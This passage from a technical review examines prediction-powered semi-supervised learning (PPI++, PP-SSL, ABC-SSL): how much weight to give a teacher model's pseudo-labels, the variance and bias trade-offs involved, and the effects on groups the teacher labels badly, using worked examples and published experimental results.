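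A single $\lambda$ can also miss useful predictions because it averages over regions where the teacher behaves differently. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct an example in which the teacher's predictions rise with the true label in half of the population and fall with it in the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so the best $\lambda$ is zero and PPI++ does no better than using the true labels alone. Using the predictions only in the half where they rise with the label reduces the variance by up to 16 percent, depending on how noisy the labels are. The estimate stays unbiased because the same restriction applies to the labelled and unlabelled inputs.

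Finding such a region requires labels, and Xu and Sun use a leave-one-out procedure to reuse the same labelled set for both the search and the estimate. Their analysis covers averages and generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. A neural network has far more parameters, and the most useful region may change as it trains.

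## How far to trust the teacher during training

A developer can't calculate the best λ directly, and it changes as the student learns. Shoham and colleagues therefore adjust λ at every training step while keeping the gradient unbiased. Frankel and colleagues argue that keeping it unbiased is too cautious when true labels are very scarce. They allow some of the teacher's bias into the gradient to reduce its noise.

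### Adjusting λ with an unbiased gradient

Shoham and colleagues call their method PP-SSL, for prediction-powered semi-supervised learning. Each training step draws $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled examples and computes three average gradients. The first, $g_n$, uses the true labels. The second, $g_n^f$, uses the teacher's labels for the same inputs, and the third, $g_N^f$, uses the teacher's labels for the unlabelled inputs. The student then moves against

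$$g^\lambda = g_n + \lambda\,(g_N^f - g_n^f).$$

This is the gradient of the corrected loss, so its expected value is the gradient of the risk for any λ chosen before the draw. The choice of λ affects only the variance.

To bound that variance, Shoham and colleagues use two quantities. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradient on one example with its true label. Let $\sigma_e^2$ be the variance of the difference between that gradient and the one with the pseudo-label. Both are worst cases over all possible student parameters. Then

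$$\mathrm{Var}(g^\lambda) \le \frac{4}{n}\left[(1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2 + \lambda^2\left(\frac{n}{N}\,\sigma^2 + \Big(1+\frac{n}{N}\Big)\sigma_e^2\right)\right],$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{1+n/N}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

The first factor lowers λ when unlabelled data are scarce, and the second lowers it when the teacher's errors vary a lot.

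In the two-group example, let the loss be half the squared difference, so that the gradient is $\theta - y$. Then $\sigma^2$ is 25 and $\sigma_e^2$ is 8, of which 4 comes from label noise and 4 from the offset in group B. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the formula gives $\lambda^* = 0.75$, while the exact optimum is 0.83. Using the formula's value raises the squared error only from 0.075 to 0.077.

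The formula works less well for a bad teacher. The best λ is zero for the earlier teacher, whose guesses are unrelated to the true labels, but the formula gives about one third. Using that value makes the variance 11 percent higher than with the true labels alone.

The bound is also loose, because its proof allows for four sources of error all pointing in the same direction. At $\lambda = 0.75$, it guarantees only that the squared error in the example is at most 0.25, which labelled-only training already achieves. With plentiful unlabelled data, the bound guarantees an improvement only if $\sigma_e^2$ is less than a third of $\sigma^2$.

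Shoham and colleagues checked the formula in four simulated regressions by comparing its λ with the one that a search found to have the lowest measured variance. The two values differed by at most 0.08, and the variance with the formula's λ was 3 to 9 percent higher.

### The update rule for λ

The algorithm never evaluates this formula, because $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are unknown. It relies on the identity

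$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g^\lambda\|^2 = \|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g^\lambda).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on λ, so the λ that makes the gradient shortest on average also has the lowest variance. The algorithm can observe the gradient's length directly. It adjusts λ with AdaGrad, a method that takes smaller steps as the slopes it has encountered add up. Write $d_t = g_N^f - g_n^f$ for the correction in round $t$. Each round has five steps:

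1. Move the student's parameters against $g_n + \lambda_t d_t$.
2. Compute the slope of the squared length with respect to λ, which is $s_t = 2\,d_t\cdot(g_n+\lambda_t d_t)$.
3. Add $s_t^2$ to a running total of the squared slopes.
4. Subtract $s_t$, divided by the square root of twice the total, from λ.
5. If λ is now below 0 or above 1, set it to the nearer limit.

Suppose the student has one parameter and λ starts at 0.5. In the first round, the true labels give a gradient of 0.6 and the correction is −0.4. The combined gradient is 0.4 and the slope is −0.32, so λ should rise. The first move is always about 0.71 long, which would take λ past its upper limit of 1, so the algorithm sets it to 1. In the second round, the true labels give a gradient of 0.2 and the correction is 0.3. Both are positive, so the correction makes the combined gradient larger, and λ falls to 0.52. Later moves tend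 to be smaller.

In a simulation with three teachers of different accuracy, λ fell from 1 to 0.92, 0.74 and 0.62 after 1,000 passes through the data. The formula's values were 0.97, 0.80 and 0.63.

### What the convergence theorem covers

For a neural network, the theorem doesn't promise the best parameters. Let $A_T$ be the expected squared length of the risk's gradient, averaged over $T$ rounds. The theorem gives this limit:

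$$A_T \le c\left[\left(\frac{V^*\beta M}{T}\right)^{1/2} + \frac{\beta M}{T} + \frac{G\,(\beta M)^{1/2}}{T}\right].$$

Here $c$ is a fixed number, $V^*$ is the variance bound at $\lambda^*$, $M$ bounds the size of the risk, $\beta$ bounds how quickly its gradient changes, and $G$ bounds the length of the gradient on any example. Knowing $\lambda^*$ from the start would remove only the third term, which comes from learning λ during training. That term soon becomes negligible because it shrinks like $1/T$, while the first shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. If a better teacher cuts $V^*$ to a quarter, the first term reaches the same size in a quarter of the rounds.

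The theorem assumes that every round draws new labelled examples. A thousand rounds with 100 labels each would need 100,000 labels, and a developer who had that many would have little need for a teacher. Shoham and colleagues instead reused 20 labels for up to 3,000 passes in one experiment and 102 labels for up to 1,000 in another. More passes over the same labels bring the student closer to the minimum of the corrected loss on those labels, but they don't remove the error from having so few.

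Reuse also changes what the rule for λ measures. If every step uses the whole dataset, as in the house-price experiment with 102 labels, the gradient at given parameters is always the same, so there is no variance between rounds to detect. Once the student reaches the minimum for the current λ, the combined gradient is zero, so the slope for λ is also zero and λ stops changing, whatever its value.

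The rule nevertheless did well in simulations with 20 labels. At four levels of teacher bias, it ended within 0.1 of the best fixed λ and had almost the same test error. In a language-model experiment by Frankel and colleagues, however, its accuracy was about 64 percent, compared with about 67 percent for the best fixed λ.

Any method that tunes λ on a few labels adds some estimation error. PPI++, the version for confidence intervals, is never worse than labelled-only estimation in large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed small samples, for the task of estimating an average with unlimited unlabelled data. For normally distributed data, tuning λ on the same labels used for the estimate beats labelled-only estimation only if the correlation between pseudo-labels and true labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. This threshold is about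 0.35 with ten labels and 0.10 with 100.

Reusing the labels this way also makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. Cross-fitting λ on two halves of the labels removes the bias from reuse but raises the required correlation to 0.58 with ten labels and 0.14 with 100. The correlation in the two-group example is 0.84, so tuning λ should be worthwhile there even with ten labels.

### The variance floor

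Frankel and colleagues object that PP-SSL always gives the gradient from the true labels its full weight. Let $\sigma_f^2$ be the variance of the gradient with a pseudo-label and $C$ its covariance with the gradient from the true label. The lowest variance that any λ can achieve, given earlier in terms of a correlation, splits into two parts:

$$\frac{S}{n} + \frac{C^2}{(n+N)\,\sigma_f^2}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

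More unlabelled data removes the second term but not the first. $S$ is the part of the variation in the true gradients that a multiple of the pseudo-label gradients cannot account for, and only more true labels can average it out. In the two-group example, $S = 25 - 21^2/25 = 7.36$, so the first term sets a floor of 0.074 with 100 labels, as found earlier, and 0.74 with ten.

The floor matters most when the teacher is good. Suppose the teacher in the example predicted the expected label exactly at every input. $S$ would then be 4, all of it from noise in the labels. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the best unbiased correction would have a squared error of 0.042, compared with 0.002 for averaging all the pseudo-labels. The correction's error is larger because it adds noise from the 100 true labels, and this teacher has no bias to correct.

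If the teacher's labels are always correct, $S$ is zero, so this problem doesn't arise. Allowing bias helps most when the teacher is right on average but wrong about individual examples.

Frankel and colleagues also cite a limit that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved for evaluating language models. If the judge model is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

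### Two weights instead of one

The method of Frankel and colleagues, ABC-SSL (for adaptive bias control), gives the three gradients separate weights that add up to 1:

$$\hat g = a\,g_n + b\,g_N^f + (1-a-b)\,g_n^f.$$

The weight $a$ applies to the true labels and $b$ to the pseudo-labels on unlabelled data. Several earlier methods are special cases.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only training | 1 | 0 |
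| Pseudo-labels on unlabelled data only | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary pseudo-label loss | $n/(n+N)$ | $N/(n+N)$ |
| PP-SSL | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| Doubly robust self-training | 1 | $N/(n+N)$ |

Let $B$ be the difference between the expected gradient with pseudo-labels and the expected gradient with true labels. The two pseudo-label gradients have the same expected value, $\nabla\mathcal{L}+B$, and together they have a weight of $1-a$. Therefore

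$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = a\,\nabla\mathcal{L} + (1-a)(\nabla\mathcal{L}+B) = \nabla\mathcal{L} + (1-a)\,B.$$

The bias depends only on $a$, and $b$ affects only the variance. For the ordinary loss, $1-a$ is $N/(n+N)$, the same fraction that appears in the bias of the estimated mean.

With very large $N$, the best $b$ for a given $a$ is $(1-a) + a\,C/\sigma_f^2$. Substituting it leaves a squared error of

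$$(1-a)^2\|B\|^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n},$$

which is smallest at

$$a^* = \frac{\|B\|^2}{\|B\|^2 + S/n}.$$

The squared error is then $a^*S/n$, so compared with the best unbiased gradient, the saving is a fraction $1-a^*$.

If the teacher's bias is small compared with $\sqrt{S/n}$, $a^*$ approaches 0 and $b$ approaches 1, so the student learns almost entirely from pseudo-labels. If the bias is large, $a^*$ approaches 1 and the method becomes PP-SSL with the best λ.

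In the two-group example, the teacher's mean error has size 1, so $\|B\|^2 = 1$. The table gives squared errors for the overall mean with unlimited unlabelled data.

| True labels, $n$ | Labelled-only | Ordinary loss | Best unbiased | Best with bias | $a^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.93 |
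| 1,000 | 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0073 | 0.99 |

Deliberate bias reduces the error by 42 percent with ten labels but by only 7 percent with 100. The formula's squared error is always at least half of the smaller of $\|B\|^2$, the squared error from relying entirely on the teacher, and $S/n$, the squared error from the best unbiased correction. A developer who knew which of these two methods was better could therefore get within a factor of two of the optimum by using that one alone.

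The floor applies to methods with a single λ. Correcting each group separately, as described earlier, can also lower it without adding bias, by reducing $S$ from 7.36 to 4. With ten labels, two of them from group B, the squared error would be 0.40, slightly lower than that of the best biased estimate. This requires knowing each example's group and having at least one label from each group.

### When the bias has to be estimated

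The figures for the best biased estimate assume that the developer knows the teacher's bias, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the same few labels. In the example, the teacher's error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8}$, so its average over ten labelled examples has a standard error of about 0.9, while the true bias has a size of 1. An estimate of 0.1 or 1.9 would be unsurprising, yet the first gives an $a$ of about 0.01 and the second an $a$ of about 0.83.

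To see how much of the gain remains, suppose the developer estimates the bias as the difference between the average pseudo-label and the best unbiased estimate, then puts the result into the formula for $a^*$. Assume also that the errors are normally distributed and $S$ is known. Adding a constant to the teacher's guesses changes its bias but not $S$. With ten labels, varying the bias this way gives the following squared errors.

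| Size of teacher's mean error | Best unbiased | Bias known | Bias estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

When the true bias is 1, only about a third of the expected gain remains. When it is 2, allowing bias makes the estimate worse, because the labels too often make the teacher look better than it is. When it is 4, the harm is smaller, because ten labels are usually enough to detect such a large bias.

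A better rule for choosing $a$ could change these numbers but could not be best in every row. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) cites Stein's classical result that, for a single average of normally distributed data, no estimator has a lower squared error than the sample mean for every possible true value. Any combination that helps when the bias is small must therefore do worse at some other bias. Mani and colleagues note that such combinations perform poorly when the bias is comparable to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it is here.

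The result is less discouraging for a student with many parameters. James and Stein showed that pulling estimates of three or more averages towards a fixed point can reduce their total squared error, whatever the true averages are. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) derives an unbiased estimate of this total error for a broad class of such methods, so an analyst can judge a set of weights without knowing the bias. But the guarantee covers only the total error, and some individual estimates can still get worse.

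### How ABC-SSL chooses its weights

ABC-SSL has two ways to set $a$ and $b$. The main one extends the rule for λ. PP-SSL can look for the shortest gradient because λ doesn't affect the gradient's expected value, but $a$ does. The expected squared length is now

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2 + 2(1-a)\,H + (1-a)^2\|B\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g), \qquad H = \nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot B.$$

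If the teacher's bias points against the true gradient, $H$ is negative. Trusting the teacher more can then shorten the gradient simply by cancelling part of what the student should learn. Frankel and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of $2(1-a)H$. The remainder is, on average, the gradient's squared error plus a constant.

To estimate $H$, the algorithm splits the labelled batch into halves, using one to estimate the true gradient and the other to estimate the teacher's bias. The halves then swap roles, and the algorithm averages the results. If the same examples supplied both estimates, their random errors would be correlated and would distort the product. AdaGrad then adjusts $a$ and $b$ together, starting from labelled-only training. The extra computation is on the labelled batch, so it is small when unlabelled examples greatly outnumber labelled ones.

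The second way estimates $\|B\|^2$, $\sigma^2$, $\sigma_f^2$ and $C$ from the two halves and puts the estimates directly into the formulas for the best weights. Frankel and colleagues use it for reinforcement learning, where the training data change as the model does. The estimate of $\|B\|^2$ is the product of the biases measured in each half, with negative values set to zero. In the two-group example, the true value is 1, and with ten labels the product has a standard deviation of 2.4. If the errors are normally distributed, the product is negative about one time in three. The method then sets $a$ to 0 and ignores the true labels in that step.

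These weights also depend on the batch the algorithm applies them to, so the formula for the squared error no longer holds exactly. Frankel and colleagues point out that taking the weights from the previous batch would fix this, though the weights would then be one step out of date.

### What its regret bound covers

In online learning, regret is the total amount by which a sequence of choices does worse than a benchmark. For the main version of ABC-SSL, the benchmark is the single pair $(a, b)$ that would have given the lowest total squared error over all $T$ steps. The regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average excess error per step shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

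The best pair can change during training, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the method will track the change. The bound also assumes fresh labelled examples in every round and an unbiased estimate of $H$. In the experiments, Frankel and colleagues smoothed this estimate over many rounds to reduce noise. They acknowledge that the smoothing adds another term to the bound.

A second theorem links the gradient's error to the student. Let $\Delta_0$ be the gap between the initial risk and the lowest possible risk. With a step size of $1/\beta$, the average squared gradient $A_T$ from PP-SSL's theorem now satisfies

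$$A_T \le \bar V + \frac{2\Delta_0\,\beta}{T},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average squared error of the gradients. Together with the regret bound, this gives ABC-SSL a lower upper limit than PP-SSL with its best fixed λ, under mild conditions. The comparison doesn't include a λ that changes during training, which is PP-SSL's main feature.

The term $\bar V$ doesn't vanish as training continues. Smaller steps average out the random part of the gradient's error over many rounds, as in PP-SSL's theorem, but the biased part stays. The weight on the teacher that minimises the error of each step can therefore be too high over a long run.

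The same problem arises when a developer draws small batches from a larger set of labels. Suppose the two-group developer has 100 labels and uses ten per step. The rule sets its target for $a$ as if there were only ten labels in total, so the target is 0.58, although the best value for 100 labels is 0.93. Training averages out the random differences between batches but not the bias, so the final squared error would be about 0.20, nearly three times that of the best unbiased correction. Three of the experiments by Frankel and colleagues used batches of 8, 16 and 32 labelled examples.

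In one of these experiments, a simulation, a linear model learned to predict which of two items has the higher score. It trained for 2,000 steps on 50 labelled pairs and 5,000 pseudo-labelled ones. With accurate teachers, ABC-SSL nearly matched training on pseudo-labels alone and beat PP-SSL, mostly on pairs with similar scores. Its accuracy declined gradually as the teacher's bias increased.

Even the most biased teacher in the simulation was quite good. The true scoring rule was a vector of 20 random weights with a length of about 4.5. The largest bias added an error of length 1 in a random direction, which changes the order of only about 7 percent of pairs. The simulation supports the claim that PP-SSL wastes a good teacher, but it doesn't test a teacher that is badly wrong.

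### Removing the remaining bias

Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps a running estimate $\xi$ of the teacher's gradient bias and subtracts $(1-a)\,\xi$ from each gradient. As training continues with fresh labels, $\xi$ approaches the true bias and the remaining error disappears. If the developer sets the step sizes for a run of $T$ rounds, the average squared gradient shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. The variant stores one extra vector the size of the model's gradient.

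With a fixed set of labels, the variant leads back to PP-SSL. The best estimate of the bias that those labels can provide is $g_n^f - g_n$, the average difference on the labelled examples. Subtracting it gives

$$\hat g - (1-a)(g_n^f - g_n) = g_n + b\,(g_N^f - g_n^f),$$

which is the PP-SSL gradient with $\lambda = b$. The bias is gone, but the variance floor is back. Escaping both would take information beyond the $n$ labels, such as evidence from another project that the teacher's bias is small.

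### One weight for every group

Each method applies the same weights to every example. Suppose the student in the two-group example predicts a separate number for each group, and the developer has ten labels, two of them from group B. At the true group means, the gradient has the same overall bias, variances and covariance as before, so the best $a$ is still 0.58. The student keeps 42 percent of the teacher's bias in each group. This does no harm in group A, where the teacher is right on average, but it makes group B's estimate about 2.1 too low.

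| Squared error with ten labels | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| Best unbiased λ | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Best $a$ and $b$ | 0.19 | 5.2 |

Both corrections beat labelled-only training in both groups. Compared with the unbiased correction, the deliberately biased one cuts group A's error by two thirds but more than doubles group B's.

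## What happens to groups the teacher serves badly

In the two-group example, a method could lower the average error while making one group's results worse. Similar but often milder effects have appeared in experiments on real images and text. These experiments also provide some evidence on whether a corrected loss protects the groups that pseudo-labels harm.

### The benefit ratio

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, compared three models on each group: one trained only on the labelled data, one trained with semi-supervised learning, and one trained on the whole dataset with every true label. Write the three accuracies on group $g$ as $a_g^{\text{lab}}$, $a_g^{\text{semi}}$ and $a_g^{\text{full}}$. The benefit ratio is

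$$\text{BR}_g = \frac{a_g^{\text{semi}} - a_g^{\text{lab}}}{a_g^{\text{full}} - a_g^{\text{lab}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the unlabelled data helped the group as much as having all the missing labels would have. A ratio of 0 means that the data made no difference, and a negative ratio means that it made the group's results worse. Zhu, Luo and Liu argue that a fair method should give every group the same ratio. Calculating the ratio requires all the true labels, so it is mainly useful for benchmarks.

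A group can have a higher benefit ratio but a smaller gain in accuracy. When Schmutz and colleagues trained a version of FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, accuracy rose from 95.3 to 97.5 percent on cars and from 70.1 to 82.5 percent on cats. Cats gained more but had the lower ratio, 0.56 compared with 0.68 for cars, because they had much more room to improve. The ratio can also vary widely when $a_g^{\text{full}}$ is close to $a_g^{\text{lab}}$, since it then divides one small difference by another.

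Zhu, Luo and Liu tested three methods: MixMatch, which averages a model's predictions for several altered copies of an image to make a pseudo-label; UDA, which trains a model to give the same prediction for an example and an altered copy; and MixText, a method for text. In the main experiments, each group had as many labelled examples as every other group, and as many unlabelled ones. On CIFAR-10 and a set of Yahoo! Answers questions, classes with higher labelled-only accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios.

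The same pattern appeared in groups that the models were not trained to predict. The models were trained to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories, and their accuracy was measured on each of the 100 finer classes within those categories. Some of the finer classes had negative ratios.

Semi-supervised learning did more damage when the labelled set was smaller and less balanced. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 150 labels, five classes had 20 labels each and the other five had ten. MixMatch lowered accuracy on two classes and UDA on four. But Zhu, Luo and Liu acknowledge that most groups that had poor accuracy with labelled data alone did not get worse. They usually gained less than the others, though some gained a lot.

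### Why a poor start may lead to a smaller gain

In self-training, a model that is bad at recognising a group also gives that group bad pseudo-labels. Zhu, Luo and Liu analyse this in a simplified setting. A model trains on the labelled data until it converges, labels the unlabelled data once, and then a new model trains on everything. Let $e_g$ be the first model's error rate on group $g$, and let $n_g$ and $N_g$ be the group's numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new model's error rate on the group is at most

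$$\frac{N_g}{n_g+N_g}\,e_g + s_g + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{n_g+N_g}}.$$

The first term is the share of wrong labels in the mixed training set. The second, $s_g$, measures how uncertain the training labels are and is close to zero if the method rounds each pseudo-label to a single class. The last term is sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, so adding unlabelled data reduces it but also adds more of the first model's mistakes.

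For labelled-only training, the corresponding limit has no pseudo-label errors but a larger sampling term, with $n_g$ in place of $n_g+N_g$. If the label-uncertainty terms are equal, comparing the two limits gives an approximate benefit ratio:

$$1 - \frac{N_g}{n_g+N_g}\cdot\frac{e_g}{\Delta_g}, \qquad \Delta_g = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{n_g}} - \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{n_g+N_g}}.$$

For a group with 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, and $\delta = 0.05$, $\Delta_g$ is about 0.27. The approximate ratio is 0.63 if the first model gets 10 percent of the group wrong, and −0.49 if it gets 40 percent wrong. The break-even error rate is about 27 percent.

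Both limits are upper bounds, not predictions, and a higher upper bound does not prove a higher error. With 100 times as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones, the first term alone is 99 percent of the labelled-only error, so the bound cannot guarantee any group a meaningful improvement. Real methods often do much better because they relabel the data repeatedly and use altered copies of each example. Zhu, Luo and Liu describe their simplified setting as a worst case. The bound supports their explanation of the unequal gains, since the starting error is the main part of the bound that differs between groups of the same size.

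### Balancing the groups and adding labels

Zhu, Luo and Liu also studied Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They divided the comments into eight groups by whether they mentioned Asian, Black, Latino or white people and whether they were toxic. They trained the first model with 400 labelled comments in their natural proportions. For the second, they reweighted the labelled data so that each group had equal weight, and for the third, they did the same to the unlabelled data as well. Finally, they added more labels.

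| Training data | Groups with a negative benefit ratio | Lowest ratio | Standard deviation of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 3 of 8 | −14% | 19 points |
| 400 labels, labelled set balanced | 2 of 8 | −11% | 17 points |
| 400 labels, both sets balanced | 1 of 8 | −7% | 15 points |
| 800 labels, both sets balanced | 0 of 8 | 4% | 8 points |

The last improvement may have taken 1,200 labels instead of 800, because an appendix gives the same mean and standard deviation for 1,200. If so, the number of labels tripled rather than doubled.

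Balancing also shifted harm from some groups to others. For non-toxic comments that mentioned white people, the ratio fell from 29 percent with unbalanced data to −7 percent after balancing both sets. For toxic ones, it rose from −10 to 41 percent. When only the labelled set was balanced, all four toxic groups had ratios of at least 20 percent, while the highest ratio for a non-toxic group was 14 percent. This suggests the model had become more likely to label any comment toxic, which helps every toxic group and hurts every non-toxic one.

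Some of the variation is probably noise. The collection had only 282 toxic comments that mentioned Latino people, and the test set was a tenth of the data, so it would have included about 28 of them. A few changed predictions could therefore change that group's ratio a lot.

A developer could not normally balance the unlabelled set as in this experiment, because the groups depend on whether each comment is toxic, and unlabelled comments lack that information. Zhu, Luo and Liu call this version impractical for that reason. Adding labels is possible but expensive. On CIFAR-100, increasing the labelled set from 500 to 4,000 images raised the mean benefit ratio from 49 to 66 percent and cut the standard deviation between classes from 33 to 17 points.

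### Later evidence from images

Schmutz and colleagues looked for similar differences between classes of images and tested whether correcting the loss would reduce them.

One of their datasets was DermaMNIST, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which one class is much more common than the others. They trained a small network on 1,000 labelled images and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data. Balanced accuracy again gives every class equal weight.

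| DermaMNIST | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 69.0% | 26.9% |
| Ordinary pseudo-label loss | 68.9% | 22.0% |
| Corrected loss | 69.3% | 28.8% |

The ordinary loss lowered balanced accuracy by nearly five points and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The model assigned the common class to too many unlabelled images, so it learned the rare classes less well. The corrected loss, which subtracts the effect of the same tendency on the labelled images, avoided the drop in balanced accuracy. Its advantage over labelled-only training is less certain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (about 2.3 points for labelled-only training and 1.0 for the corrected loss).

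The benefit is harder to judge on CIFAR-10 because the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. When Schmutz and colleagues tried to correct the original FixMatch, training was unstable and the results were much worse than with labelled data alone. They therefore added heavily distorted images to the labelled part of the loss, which made the correction work but lowered the accuracy of the uncorrected method.

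| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 87.3% | 70.1% |
| Modified FixMatch | 93.9% | 82.3% |
| Modified FixMatch, corrected | 95.4% | 87.2% |
| Original FixMatch | 95.5% | 86.9% |

Compared with the modified FixMatch, the correction improved the worst class by nearly five points and halved the standard deviation of the benefit ratios, from 0.12 to 0.06. Compared with the original FixMatch, it improved the worst class by only 0.3 points, well within the uncertainty. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, the modified FixMatch lowered worst-class accuracy from 28 to 23 percent, while the original reached 29 percent and the corrected version reached 31 percent. These figures come from one run, and each class has 100 test images, so the original and corrected versions differ by two images.

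Teachers can also start with much larger gaps in accuracy between groups. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) begins with a classifier that correctly identified the sex of 97.9 percent of men but only 48.6 percent of women in a balanced set of 2,504 face images. Fine-tuning it on true labels from another collection, FairFace, narrowed the gap to 26 points but did not close it.

*Fairness Without Labels* proposes balancing the pseudo-labels, which might reduce errors. If the original classifier labelled a group with equal numbers of men and women, about three quarters of its labels would be "man", and a third of those would be wrong. Only about 4 percent of its "woman" labels would be wrong. Selecting equal numbers of each label would therefore reduce the overall error rate from 27 to 19 percent. The selected "man" labels would still include many women, and balancing would not correct those errors.

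### Four experiments with a planted bias

Shoham and colleagues tested whether PP-SSL, their method for adjusting $\lambda$ during training, protects groups that a teacher labels badly. They created such a group in each of four experiments.

| Task | True labels | Unlabelled examples | Badly served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 20 | About 1,000 | The 20% with the highest outcomes before noise |
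| Californian house prices | 102 | More than 16,000 | The most expensive 60% |
| Age from a photograph | 698 | 16,288 | One of two age bands |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,500 | 40,500 | Distorted images of cats, dogs and deer |

The experiments compared PP-SSL with training on labelled data alone, the ordinary pseudo-label loss, and the method from *PPI++* (2023), which chooses one value of $\lambda$ from the data and keeps it fixed.

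In the simulation, the teacher used the true rule for group A. Every outcome in group B included an extra amount, averaging between 0.1 and 7, that the teacher's predictions left out. The students were linear models that took each example's group as an input. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary loss worked well in group A but did worse than labelled-only training in group B. PP-SSL usually had the lowest error in group B when the teacher's bias was large, and it also outperformed PPI++.

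The correction reduced group B's disadvantage without removing it. When the added amount averaged 5, the teacher's mean squared error in group B was about 27, while PP-SSL's was 4.1. Noise alone accounts for an error of 2 in group B and 1 in group A, so PP-SSL's avoidable error was 2.1 in group B and 1.1 in group A. Only about four of the 20 true labels came from group B, which limits how precisely any student can learn the offset. In another version, the students were not given each example's group. PP-SSL still did best in group B when the bias was large, but overall errors were higher than when the students had this information.

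For house prices, the teacher trained on 51 examples from the cheaper group and between one and 51 from the more expensive group. The student was again a linear model. As the teacher's data became more unbalanced, PP-SSL and PPI++ tended to do better than the other methods. They performed about as well as each other, so adjusting $\lambda$ during training brought no clear benefit over choosing it beforehand.

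In the age-estimation experiment, which used a neural network, the ordinary loss gave a higher average error than training on labelled data alone. Both corrected methods gave a lower error than that, and PP-SSL did noticeably better than PPI++. Even a weak teacher was useful once the loss corrected for its errors. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which age band had fewer training examples, so the results are better evidence about under-represented groups in general than about younger or older people in particular.

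The teacher trained on 5,000 undistorted CIFAR-10 images. Shoham and colleagues then applied a distortion, such as spatter or noise, to every image of a cat, dog or deer in the students' training and test sets. The teacher and students were linear classifiers on features from a pre-trained network. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on these three classes at the strongest level of each distortion.

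| Distortion | Teacher | Labelled-only | Ordinary loss | PPI++ | PP-SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 64.2 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| Saturation | 51.1 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 67.9 | 72.9 |
| Shot noise | 51.9 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Spatter | 12.6 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 56.4 | 58.1 |
| Speckle noise | 48.1 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 62.3 | 65.8 |

On the distorted classes, PP-SSL improved on labelled-only training by 5 to 44 points, and its accuracy on the seven undistorted classes fell by at most 0.6 points. PPI++ also helped the distorted classes, but it lost about three points on the others. There were ten tests, half with strong distortion and half with mild. PPI++ had lower overall accuracy than labelled-only training in five of them, while PP-SSL had the highest overall accuracy of the four students in nine. In the remaining test, which had mild distortion, PP-SSL scored 81.2 percent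 and labelled-only training scored 81.4. The ordinary loss always gave an overall accuracy within half a point of labelled-only training.

The labelled-only results are suspiciously low, especially for spatter. About 1,350 of the 4,500 labelled images should have been distorted cats, dogs and deer, yet the student was hardly better at classifying such images than a teacher that had never trained on any. Shoham and colleagues report that PP-SSL converged faster than the other methods. The others may not have finished learning after 100 passes through the data, in which case part of PP-SSL's advantage comes from faster training.

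Because the bias was planted, these experiments show that the correction can work when a teacher has a large, known weakness in one group, but not how often teachers have such weaknesses. The groups also depend on the outcome (the simulated value, the price, the person's age or the class of the image), unlike groups such as speakers with a particular accent.

Grouping examples by their outcomes can also make a good model look biased. Suppose a model predicts, for each house, the exact average price of houses with the same features. Some houses are in the expensive group because they sold for more than similar houses, so the model's predictions for that group will be too low on average. Part of a teacher's error on expensive houses would therefore remain even if the teacher had trained on plenty of them.

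### One correction weight or several

PP-SSL still uses a single $\lambda$ for all groups. Separating the groups can help in two ways, only one of which requires different values of $\lambda$.

In the original two-group example, correcting each group separately reduces the squared error of the overall mean from 0.075 to 0.042, even though the best $\lambda$ is 0.99 in both groups.

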